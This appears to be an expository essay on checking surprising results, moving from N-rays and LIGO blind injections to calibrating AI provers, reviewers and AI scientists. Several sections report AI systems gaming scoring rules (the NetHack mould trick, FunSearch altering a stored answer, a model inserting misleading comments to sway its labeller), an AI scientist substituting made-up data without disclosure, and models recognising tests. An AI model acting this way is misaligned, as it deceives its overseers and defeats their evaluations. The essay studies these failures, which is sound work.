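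In a blind test, the people who take or analyse the measurements don't know which outcome would favour the claim, so their hopes can't sway the result. In blind analysis, physicists hide the answer from themselves, for example by having a computer add a secret number to the result, and reveal it only after they have fixed every step of the analysis. Blinding would have kept Einstein and de Haas from ending their search for errors at the value they expected, because they wouldn't have known they had reached it. But blinding does not catch faulty equipment, such as OPERA's loose cable, which delayed the time signal regardless of what the analysts knew.

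A planted signal tests the whole process, including the people. A few colleagues secretly insert a fake signal or error and see whether the others find it and handle it correctly. If the others miss it, they would probably miss a real one of the same kind.

### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. Physicists had discovered several kinds of radiation in the previous decade, including X-rays, so the claim was not outlandish. Observers detected N-rays by watching for slight changes in the brightness of a spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint in a dark room. Within a year at least 30 papers had confirmed them, according to Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, but many skilled physicists saw no such changes.

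Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* that September. His hosts showed him a spark that supposedly dimmed when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. When Wood saw no change, they said his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when his hand was in the way. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and dimming while he held his hand still.

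In the next experiment, an aluminium prism supposedly bent the rays and spread them into a spectrum. The observer located the bright parts of the spectrum by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it. Wood took the prism away in the dark. According to the American Physical Society's *Robert Wood debunks N-rays*, Blondlot went on reporting the same pattern. Wood then asked his hosts to use the paint to tell which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

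Finally, they told Wood that a steel file gave off rays that made a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still saw the clock more clearly.

Wood's tests worked because he removed the supposed cause without telling the observers. If they had known the prism was gone, they would probably have stopped seeing the spectrum, and the test would have seemed to confirm the rays. Blondlot's laboratory also offered photographs as objective evidence, but the experimenter who made them knew when the rays were present. The experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds to build up two images, one with the rays and one without, and could have unintentionally held it slightly longer on one side. Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs through two sealed, identical-looking screens, only one of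 which would block the rays. One person would change the screens and keep a record, while another exposed the plates without knowing which screen was in place.

Hines cites a historian who found that the French Academy received only one more paper confirming N-rays in the following years. Blondlot kept looking for the rays even after retiring in 1909.

### The memory of water

In *Nature* on 30 June 1988, the immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his team reported that certain white blood cells reacted to an antibody solution even when it was so diluted that probably no antibody was left. Benveniste ran a laboratory near Paris for INSERM, the French medical research institute. If true, the result would have supported homeopathy and contradicted basic chemistry. Before publishing, the journal had asked for the result to be repeated elsewhere, and laboratories in four countries had done so.

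About four weeks later *Nature* published the findings of its own investigators, who had watched the team repeat the experiment. They were John Maddox, the journal's editor; James Randi, a magician; and Walter Stewart, an expert on scientific fraud. The team ran seven repeats, according to the newsletter Science Frontiers. For three of them, the investigators had the test tubes randomly coded twice, so that the person assessing the cells could not know which tubes had held antibody. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* reports that the investigators wrapped the codes in foil, sealed them in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling.

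All three trials were negative. The investigators did not allege fraud, but concluded that the laboratory had "fostered and then cherished a delusion" about its data. Benveniste replied that the blinded trials had worked poorly because of erratic controls. He also resented the investigators' conduct, which included Randi doing magic tricks during a crucial test. Garfield wrote in *Contrary to Nature?* that many scientists could not understand why the journal had handled the episode as it did.

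Three trials are not many, and a bad batch of cells could spoil a few experiments. A blind test therefore needs some built-in calibration. Including tubes of ordinary-strength antibody among the coded ones would answer Benveniste's objection. If the assessor can't pick those out, the trial is not evidence for either side. If the assessor picks them out but finds nothing in the extreme dilutions, erratic cells are an unlikely explanation.

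The earlier confirmations were weaker evidence than they seemed. The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?* reports that the results were negative whenever the blinding was adequate. Laboratories that repeat an experiment without blinding can all make the same error, as the many French observers of N-rays did.

### LIGO's secret signal

LIGO's two detectors had found no gravitational waves by 2009, and the collaboration wanted to know whether it would handle a real one properly. Its members agreed that a few of them could secretly add fake signals to the data. Those few might add none, one or several, and would keep the details in an envelope until the searches were complete.

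On 16 September 2010 both detectors recorded a strong signal that rose in pitch, as theory predicts when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute. They knew it might be a fake but still asked partner observatories to photograph the part of the sky it seemed to come from, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*.

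The team then had to estimate how often noise would produce such a coincidence. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, explain the method. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second. The analysts shifted one detector's data by more than that and searched again, so any matches they found had to be accidental. With 100 different shifts they found nothing as strong, but this showed only that such accidents happen less than once in 23 years. They then tried every multiple of five seconds over four months of data, which was equivalent to 200,000 years of observation, and found five matches. There were also six categories of event in which a signal could have turned up, so they multiplied the rate by six to allow for the look-elsewhere effect:

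$$\frac{5}{200{,}000\ \text{years}} \times 6 \approx \frac{1}{6{,}700\ \text{years}}$$

The analysts reported this as once in 7,000 years. The figure was cautious because all five matches paired the suspected signal at one site with unrelated noise at the other. When they left out the seconds around the signal, no matches remained.

They also checked seismometers, microphones and magnetometers, and ruled out a burst of instrument noise nine seconds earlier as the cause. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee reviewed the evidence, and the collaboration voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 colleagues and another 100 on video, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

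The exercise also exposed errors in the planted signal. The analysts inferred two black holes, but their colleagues had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The colleagues had used old software with two bugs, and the analysts recovered the right answers once they allowed for these.

An earlier planted signal had shown that a routine filter could remove a real signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the planted signal coincided with strong ground vibration in Louisiana. The filter had removed the data from that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates.

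Planted signals can become artifacts if nobody records them. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (*GW070605*, 2026) searched LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong event about once in a billion years. They had already excluded every planted signal on record, but eventually found traces of an unrecorded one in the channel that controls one of the mirrors. Their estimate accounted only for noise, so it could not rule out a planted signal. OPERA's six-sigma figure similarly did not account for a loose cable.

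### Shuffled labels and sealed data

People can test AI systems in similar ways. The simplest is to ask a system questions that have known answers and resemble the one it answered surprisingly. If a system predicts that an untested drug will slow a disease, researchers can ask it about similar drugs whose trials ended after its training and compare its predictions with the results.

LIGO's time shifts have a counterpart for patterns in data. Suppose an AI system seems to predict from brain scans which patients will develop dementia. Researchers can shuffle the outcomes so that each scan carries another patient's result, train the system again and test it on patients it has not seen. It should now do no better than guessing. If it still scores well, the procedure is creating the pattern. The researchers repeat this m times and count the number of shuffled runs, b, that score at least as well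 as the real one. The probability of so good a score by chance is then about

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Similarly, LIGO's first 100 time shifts were too few to show that false alarms were rarer than once in 23 years.

The test has a serious limitation, because shuffled labels expose faults in the procedure but not a misleading pattern that is really in the data. Suppose the hospital used an older scanner for most of the patients who later developed dementia, and the system learned to recognise the scanner. Shuffling breaks the link between scanner and outcome too, so the system will fail on the shuffled data just as it would if it had learned to recognise early signs of dementia.

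Sealing the test data until the analysis is final serves the same purpose as blind analysis. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer called Skepthical and froze it on 21 April 2026. They then tested it on astrophysics papers that appeared the next day, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. The papers were also too new to be in the training data of any model they used, which prevents one form of data leakage.

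The scoring needs checking as well. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter describes a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five language technology papers and found evaluation mistakes in all five. In one case, two systems had identical scores because of a software bug.

### Asking for proofs of false statements

When a model produces a supposed proof of a surprising theorem, it helps to know how often it does so for false statements. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured this with problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They had a language model alter each problem so that it was false but plausible. For example, where the original task was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, the altered task was to prove that it has none. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the results and kept 501. Another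 member of the team reviewed 100 of these and found one that might be true.

The best of eleven models, OpenAI's GPT-5, produced a proof of the false statement in 28.5 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in 33.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1 per cent. An AI judge classified the answers and agreed with human labels 95 per cent of the time.

These rates belong in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Even if GPT-5 claimed a proof of every true statement, its claim would multiply the odds that a statement is true by only 1/0.285, or about 3.5. A mathematician who gave a theorem one chance in a hundred of being true should still think it very unlikely after GPT-5 claimed to have proved it.

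*QEDBENCH* (2026) includes expert comments on how such proofs go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on made-up facts when asked to prove a false statement about networks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute a false statement in algebra, but still concluded that the statement was correct.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) collects claims that recent research papers have refuted, such as conjectures with new counterexamples, and asks models to prove them. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, sometimes did.

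A model can get a perfect score on a small test set and still be prone to error. If it accepts 6 per cent of false statements as true, it has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them. A perfect score on 50 false statements therefore supports a likelihood ratio of around 17, which is far better than 3.5 but not enough to establish a very improbable theorem.

### Planting errors in papers

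People increasingly use AI to review research, so they need to know what it misses. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors in them. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The team also gave each of the twelve reviewers clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. The table shows the percentage of errors that some of these reviewers caught. The detailed instructions ran to hundreds of lines, while the short ones just asked for a referee's report.

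| Reviewer | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3 | 81.1 | 18.2 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.5, short instructions | 60.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3 | 51.1 | 11.1 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instructions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
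| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A reviewer's failure to find errors is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound in some cases and fairly good evidence in others. The strength of that evidence depends on the reviewer's instructions as well as the model. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 28.8 per cent of the astrophysics errors with short instructions and 61.0 per cent with detailed ones. In those tests it wrote 21 programs to check the papers with the detailed instructions and none with the short ones. Calibration results apply only to the tested combination of model, instructions and tools.

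Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading models, 30 per cent of these objections were wrong in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Other AI models did most of the judging, and a human checked their verdicts on detection for only one paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined total may be high partly because the systems flagged many things.

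### From known cases to unknown ones

Calibration is informative only if the known cases resemble the one in doubt. Surprising conclusions tend to concern questions nobody has answered, and some evidence suggests that models are less reliable on such questions. Petrov and colleagues tested models on false statements based on problems they could solve and on problems they couldn't. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21 per cent of the false statements in the first group and 47 per cent in the second. Someone who calibrated it only on problems it could solve would have underestimated its error rate on the others by more than half.

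Changing the subject can have a similar effect. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58 per cent of the planted citation errors in machine learning but only 18 per cent in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature and that general knowledge was enough to detect more of the errors in that field. Skepthical, which has to read each cited paper, did about equally well in both fields. Checks that rely less on a model's existing knowledge may therefore transfer better to unfamiliar questions.

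Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made it harder by deleting information. Either set would have given a precise score, but nobody knows which is closer to the mistakes in real papers. LIGO had a milder version of this problem. Its planted signals had the shapes that theory predicted, so they could not show whether the team would recognise something unexpected.

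### When a model recognises the test

Calibration also assumes that the system behaves the same way during the test as in ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For any one test and one real example picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group. These figures don't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

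Models respond to how a request is worded. Petrov and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could disprove most of the false statements when asked to, but produced false proofs 55.5 per cent of the time when asked to prove them. A model that had learned to be suspicious of requests that look like tests might score well on false theorems and still go along with a user who sincerely believed one. People can partly guard against this with paired questions like those Gorbett and colleagues used, asking for proofs of the claim and of its opposite in separate sessions.

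LIGO solved this by hiding its tests among real work. Its scientists knew that any signal might be fake but couldn't tell which ones were, so they had to treat each one as real. A journal that uses an AI reviewer could do the same by planting errors in a few of the manuscripts it sends the reviewer each month. It would have to make the altered manuscripts look like the others, and keep a record of every change so that no planted error was published.

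## The artifacts that AI systems produce

Planted errors only test for faults that someone thought to plant, so people who check AI systems need to know which artifacts to expect. Users of older instruments already know what to look for. Photographers recognise lens flare, and radio astronomers now recognise the signal from an opened microwave oven. Researchers have described several common artifacts of AI systems, and the table gives one way to look for each.

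| Artifact | What goes wrong | A check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Information about the answers reaches the model before the test | Test the model on data collected after it was finished |
| Shortcut | The model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer for an irrelevant reason | Change that feature and leave everything else alone |
| Processing artifact | A step in preparing the data creates the pattern | Look for the pattern in the raw data |
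| Exploited scoring rule | The system earns a high score without doing the task | Examine what the system did to earn the score |
| Selective reporting | The system runs many trials and reports the best one | Read the logs of all the trials |

The types overlap, and researchers in different fields give the same fault different names.

### Data leakage

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The test score is a fair guide to how the model will do on new cases only if nothing about the test answers has reached the model beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. They sort leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

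- The researchers fail to separate the training data from the test data. Some have no test set at all, and others leave copies of the same case in both sets.
- The model uses information it should not have. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue, but its training and test sets contained images of the same patients.

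Kapoor and Narayanan examined one subject, civil war prediction, in detail. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information passed between the two. In another, some of the variables were stand-ins for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

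All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals. Nobody could have caught the errors just by reading the papers, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list maintained by Kapoor and Narayanan. By May 2024 the list had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. One review of 171 law papers found leakage or similar faults in 156 of them.

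These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because researchers may be more likely to review fields where they already suspect trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the total a vast underestimate. They point out in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code.

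Most of the papers on the list describe models that researchers trained on their own datasets. Methods for preventing leakage in such studies have improved. Lyon (2024) describes guidelines in which 19 researchers recommend 32 practices for using machine learning in science. Leakage is a harder problem with large language models, because they learn from so much of the internet that public test questions almost inevitably end up in their training data. An outsider could find the leaks in the civil war papers by reading the code, but usually only a language model's developer can search its training text. Outsiders therefore have to test the model on material it can't have seen, such as papers published after its training or puzzles invented for the test.

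### Shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what the networks were detecting. Like the earlier teams, they took their positive and negative cases from different places, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and about 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections would separate positive from negative cases perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

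The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, which came from a single region and seemed less likely to contain such differences. Those networks did equally well on new Spanish images but also did badly on images from the original two collections. Simpler models also did badly on images from outside the collections they were trained on.

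To find the shortcuts, the team mapped which parts of each image most affected the networks' answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the small letters that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. The team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. Adding the letter typical of positive cases raised an image's predicted chance of COVID-19, and adding the one typical of negative cases lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The swaps are better evidence than the maps because the team changed only the suspected cause.

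Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will score better than chance at both without detecting any sign of illness. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

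Some shortcuts are harder to see than letters. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts. Developers now have more ways to discourage shortcuts, such as training a network on records of where radiologists look. But *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a more recent paper on chest X-rays, still treats the use of wrong cues as a major concern.

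### The cancer microbiome

In 2020 Gregory Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different kinds of tumour contain different microbes. They searched genetic sequences from a large American collection of tumour samples for traces of microbes, then trained machine-learning models to identify the type of cancer from those traces. The models distinguished among 33 types with near-perfect accuracy, which raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from microbial traces in blood.

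*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found two fundamental errors. One was in identifying the microbes. Sequencing machines read genetic material in short fragments, and software assigns each fragment to a species by comparing it with a database of known genomes. Errors in the database and the software's methods produced millions of false detections of bacteria in the original analysis, and most of the fragments counted as bacterial were human.

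The other error explains why the models did so well. Several centres had sequenced the tumours with different equipment, so Poore and colleagues adjusted the numbers to make them comparable. They used a method called Voom-SNM. Its Voom step converts a count of r fragments from one microbe, in a sample with R fragments in total, into

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{r + 0.5}{R + 1} \times 10^6\right)$$

The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. This works well for data with few zeros, such as the gene activity measurements statisticians designed it for. But most microbes are absent from most tumours, and when a microbe is absent, r is zero and the result depends only on R. A sample with one million fragments gets a value of about −1, and a sample with four million gets about −3. The adjusted data therefore contain a difference between two samples that both lack the microbe.

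The correction for sequencing centre could then tie such differences to particular cancers. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* explains that the centres had handled different mixes of tumours. Ten types came only from the University of North Carolina, and Washington University had handled just four. A correction that shifts all the samples from one centre therefore also shifts that centre's tumour types relative to the others. Gihawi and colleagues found that the adjusted data contained a distinctive signature for each cancer type even where the original counts were all zeros.

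Testing on held-back samples could not have exposed this, because those samples carried the same signature. The team could have caught it with a null test, by putting a microbe with no fragments in any sample through the adjustment, which would have produced a pattern from nothing. Some of the microbes the models relied on most had also never been found in people, which was another clue.

By the time of the reanalysis, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data, for example to predict breast cancer survival. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature*, evidently this one, had leakage and gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the error. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. According to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, Poore and colleagues argue that they refined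 their approach in a later study and have answered the criticisms. The retraction removes the main evidence that a tumour's microbes reveal its type, but it doesn't show that tumours contain no microbes.

### Exploited scoring rules

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. The system tries different actions, a program scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. If there is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task, the procedure will favour it.

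*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working with them. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. They used the game's own points as the score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

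The boat's failure was obvious to anyone who watched it, but a 2024 case looked at first like a breakthrough. Researchers were training a system to play *NetHack*, a dungeon game, and its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier systems had often failed, but this one was recorded as succeeding 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers examined its games, they found that it had stayed on the first level, hunted for a yellow mould and eaten it. This causes hallucinations in the game, which change every monster's appearance at random each turn. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a success.

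None of the earlier systems tested in the same game had found this loophole. The researchers suspected that theirs found it because it explored the game more thoroughly. If so, a scoring rule that has worked for years can fail with a more capable system, and people can't assume that a list of known loopholes is complete.

The scorer may itself be an AI model. In another 2024 project, one language model wrote programming puzzles meant to cover as many combinations of skills as possible, and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began writing in the comments of simple, unrelated programs that they required advanced skills, and the second model copied these claims into its labels. The collection looked varied but was mostly irrelevant code. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model. People who ask one model to check another's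 conclusion can likewise give it the evidence without the first model's explanation.

These cases show that many kinds of AI systems exploit their scoring rules, and that the problem has persisted in language models. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

### Selective reporting by AI scientists

Some AI systems now propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults also found in human research. They invented a puzzle so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

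Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They took five versions of a project that ranked in the same order on training data and on the final test, then swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training results had the best test score and vice versa. The table shows how often in 200 trials each system selected the version with the best training results and the version with the worst.

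| Version selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems' choices therefore depended on the test scores, especially those of The AI Scientist v2. Preferring a method that does well on the test is not foolish in itself, since a method can do well in training by memorising the examples. The trouble is that a test score used to choose the winner no longer measures the winner fairly. Suppose a system tries 100 methods that are all really 70 per cent accurate and tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

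$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The look-elsewhere effect applies here too, so the best of 100 independent scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The system will report an accuracy of nearly 74 per cent, but its accuracy on fresh examples will be about 70 per cent.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by reversing 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers at random. Even someone who knew the rule could then expect to score only about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system looked at the test answers during training. But in three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 100 per cent. It had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and it sometimes did not disclose this in its papers.

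The systems also made arbitrary choices. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18 per cent of the time when it had no previous scores, and 47 per cent of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.

Finally, Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to decide whether each project had a particular fault, which half of them did. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51 per cent of the time, about as good as chance. Given the project's code and logs too, it was right 74 per cent of the time, although it still wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the sound projects. The team had planted some of the faults, and planted faults may differ from natural ones. But no auditor could find a discarded trial in a paper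 that doesn't mention it, so journals have good reason to ask for the logs.

Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, which used models that are now old. But in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) concluded that even the leading language models still fabricate results and miss hidden errors.

### Surprises that proved real

Dharna and colleagues also describe several strange results from AI systems that were not artifacts, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every strange result as one. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, one of its moves was so unconventional that some players watching thought the operator had placed the stone by mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

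In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated lasers, crystals and other equipment at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and kept useful combinations for later designs. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons linked in three possible ways. Combining the pairs should have allowed at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later the program had found a design with ten.

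Krenn spent several days discussing the result with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, before they understood it. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities. This made the photons' crystal of origin another property that could be entangled. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about and that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. The physicists then extended the technique to other cases by hand, and other groups have since confirmed some of their predictions in the laboratory.

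The *NetHack* system's 40 per cent and Krenn's ten dimensions both looked too good to be true, but their scoring programs measured different things. The *NetHack* program checked for a symbol that usually meant the player had reached the Oracle. Krenn's program calculated the entanglement itself, using known rules for how each piece of equipment affects light, so a design could hardly score well without producing entanglement. The ten-dimensional result exceeded a limit that Krenn had assumed but that physics did not impose.

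The same AI system can produce both real discoveries and artifacts. DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write programs that construct large sets of points with no three in a line. In 2023 it found larger sets in high dimensions than mathematicians had known. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls that it also found where the computer's memory stored the correct answer to a problem and changed that answer to one that was easier to achieve. A real discovery by a system is therefore weak evidence that its next surprising result is sound.

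### Between signal and noise

When a model relies on a pattern that people can't see, the pattern may be a real signal, random noise or, as the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues, a processing artifact. Processing artifacts arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. They are reproducible and can help to predict things, but they mislead people who do not know where they come from.

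Buckner compares these artifacts to the Doppler effect. If a train with a 400-hertz horn passes at 30 metres per second, a person by the track hears a pitch of about 439 hertz as it approaches and 368 as it leaves. Anyone can repeat the observation, but a listener who did not know about the effect might conclude that the horn had changed its note. Once physicists understood that motion causes the shift, they could use it to measure speed, and weather forecasters now do this with radar.

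Buckner was trying to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. In a famous case, a network correctly identifies a picture of a panda, but after a change too small for people to notice, it labels the picture a gibbon. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained on different data, and the obvious explanation, that networks respond to noise, did not explain why.

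In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested whether the alterations contain useful information. They trained a network on ordinary pictures and then altered the pictures to fool it, so that it might classify a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the first network's wrong answer and trained a second network on these pictures alone. To a person, the pictures would have looked mislabelled. Yet the second network reliably gave the correct labels for ordinary, unaltered pictures. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them.

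A second experiment used training pictures without these fragile patterns. Networks trained on these pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, as one would expect if the patterns were useful.

Eric Wallace, a computer scientist, objected that the second network might have learned from the first. The first network had trained on correct labels, and it had determined how the pictures were altered and therefore which wrong labels went with them, so information about the right answers could have leaked through it. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that this kind of transfer was happening but denied that it undermined their conclusion, because the second network could only do well on real pictures if what it received from the first was useful for recognising them.

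A similar objection was that the alterations might have contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. One version of the experiment addressed this by giving every class a fixed wrong label. If all the dogs were labeled "cat", a network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on ordinary pictures. The networks still did well on ordinary pictures, so they must have relied more on the invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues have the stronger argument, although they agree that some adversarial examples come from errors in a network and contain nothing useful.

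Their experiments show that the patterns are predictive, but Buckner points out that the patterns could still come from the way networks process pictures rather than from the world. They might be real, like the colours in some birds' feathers that most people can't see. Or a network might resemble a common method of approximating a signal by adding up smooth waves. Wherever the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help a doctor time the beats but mislead one who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

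Buckner recommends working out which designs and settings produce which patterns, and analysing the same data with many different methods to see which patterns survive. Engineers have done the first for some image generators, whose pictures used to contain a faint checkerboard. They traced the checkerboard to a step that enlarges the image, which let them reduce the pattern. Comparing methods is less decisive, because networks of different designs may share an artifact. One adversarial picture can fool many networks, for instance, and this could be due to either a real pattern in the world or a quirk that neural networks share.

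### Recorded race in X-rays

One medical finding is still hard to classify. In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Radiologists can't do this and knew of no feature that would make it possible.

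The team tested several explanations. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance, with a score of 0.55, and differences in disease did not explain the result either. The networks still predicted race when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly tell they were X-rays. No single body part or level of image detail seemed responsible.

In 2024 William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that how hospitals take and process the images is part of the answer. Changing technical properties such as contrast and framing shifted the networks' predictions of race, and some of these properties differed between racial groups in the original hospital data. Adjusting for such differences also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in some groups. Other causes probably contribute to the effect.

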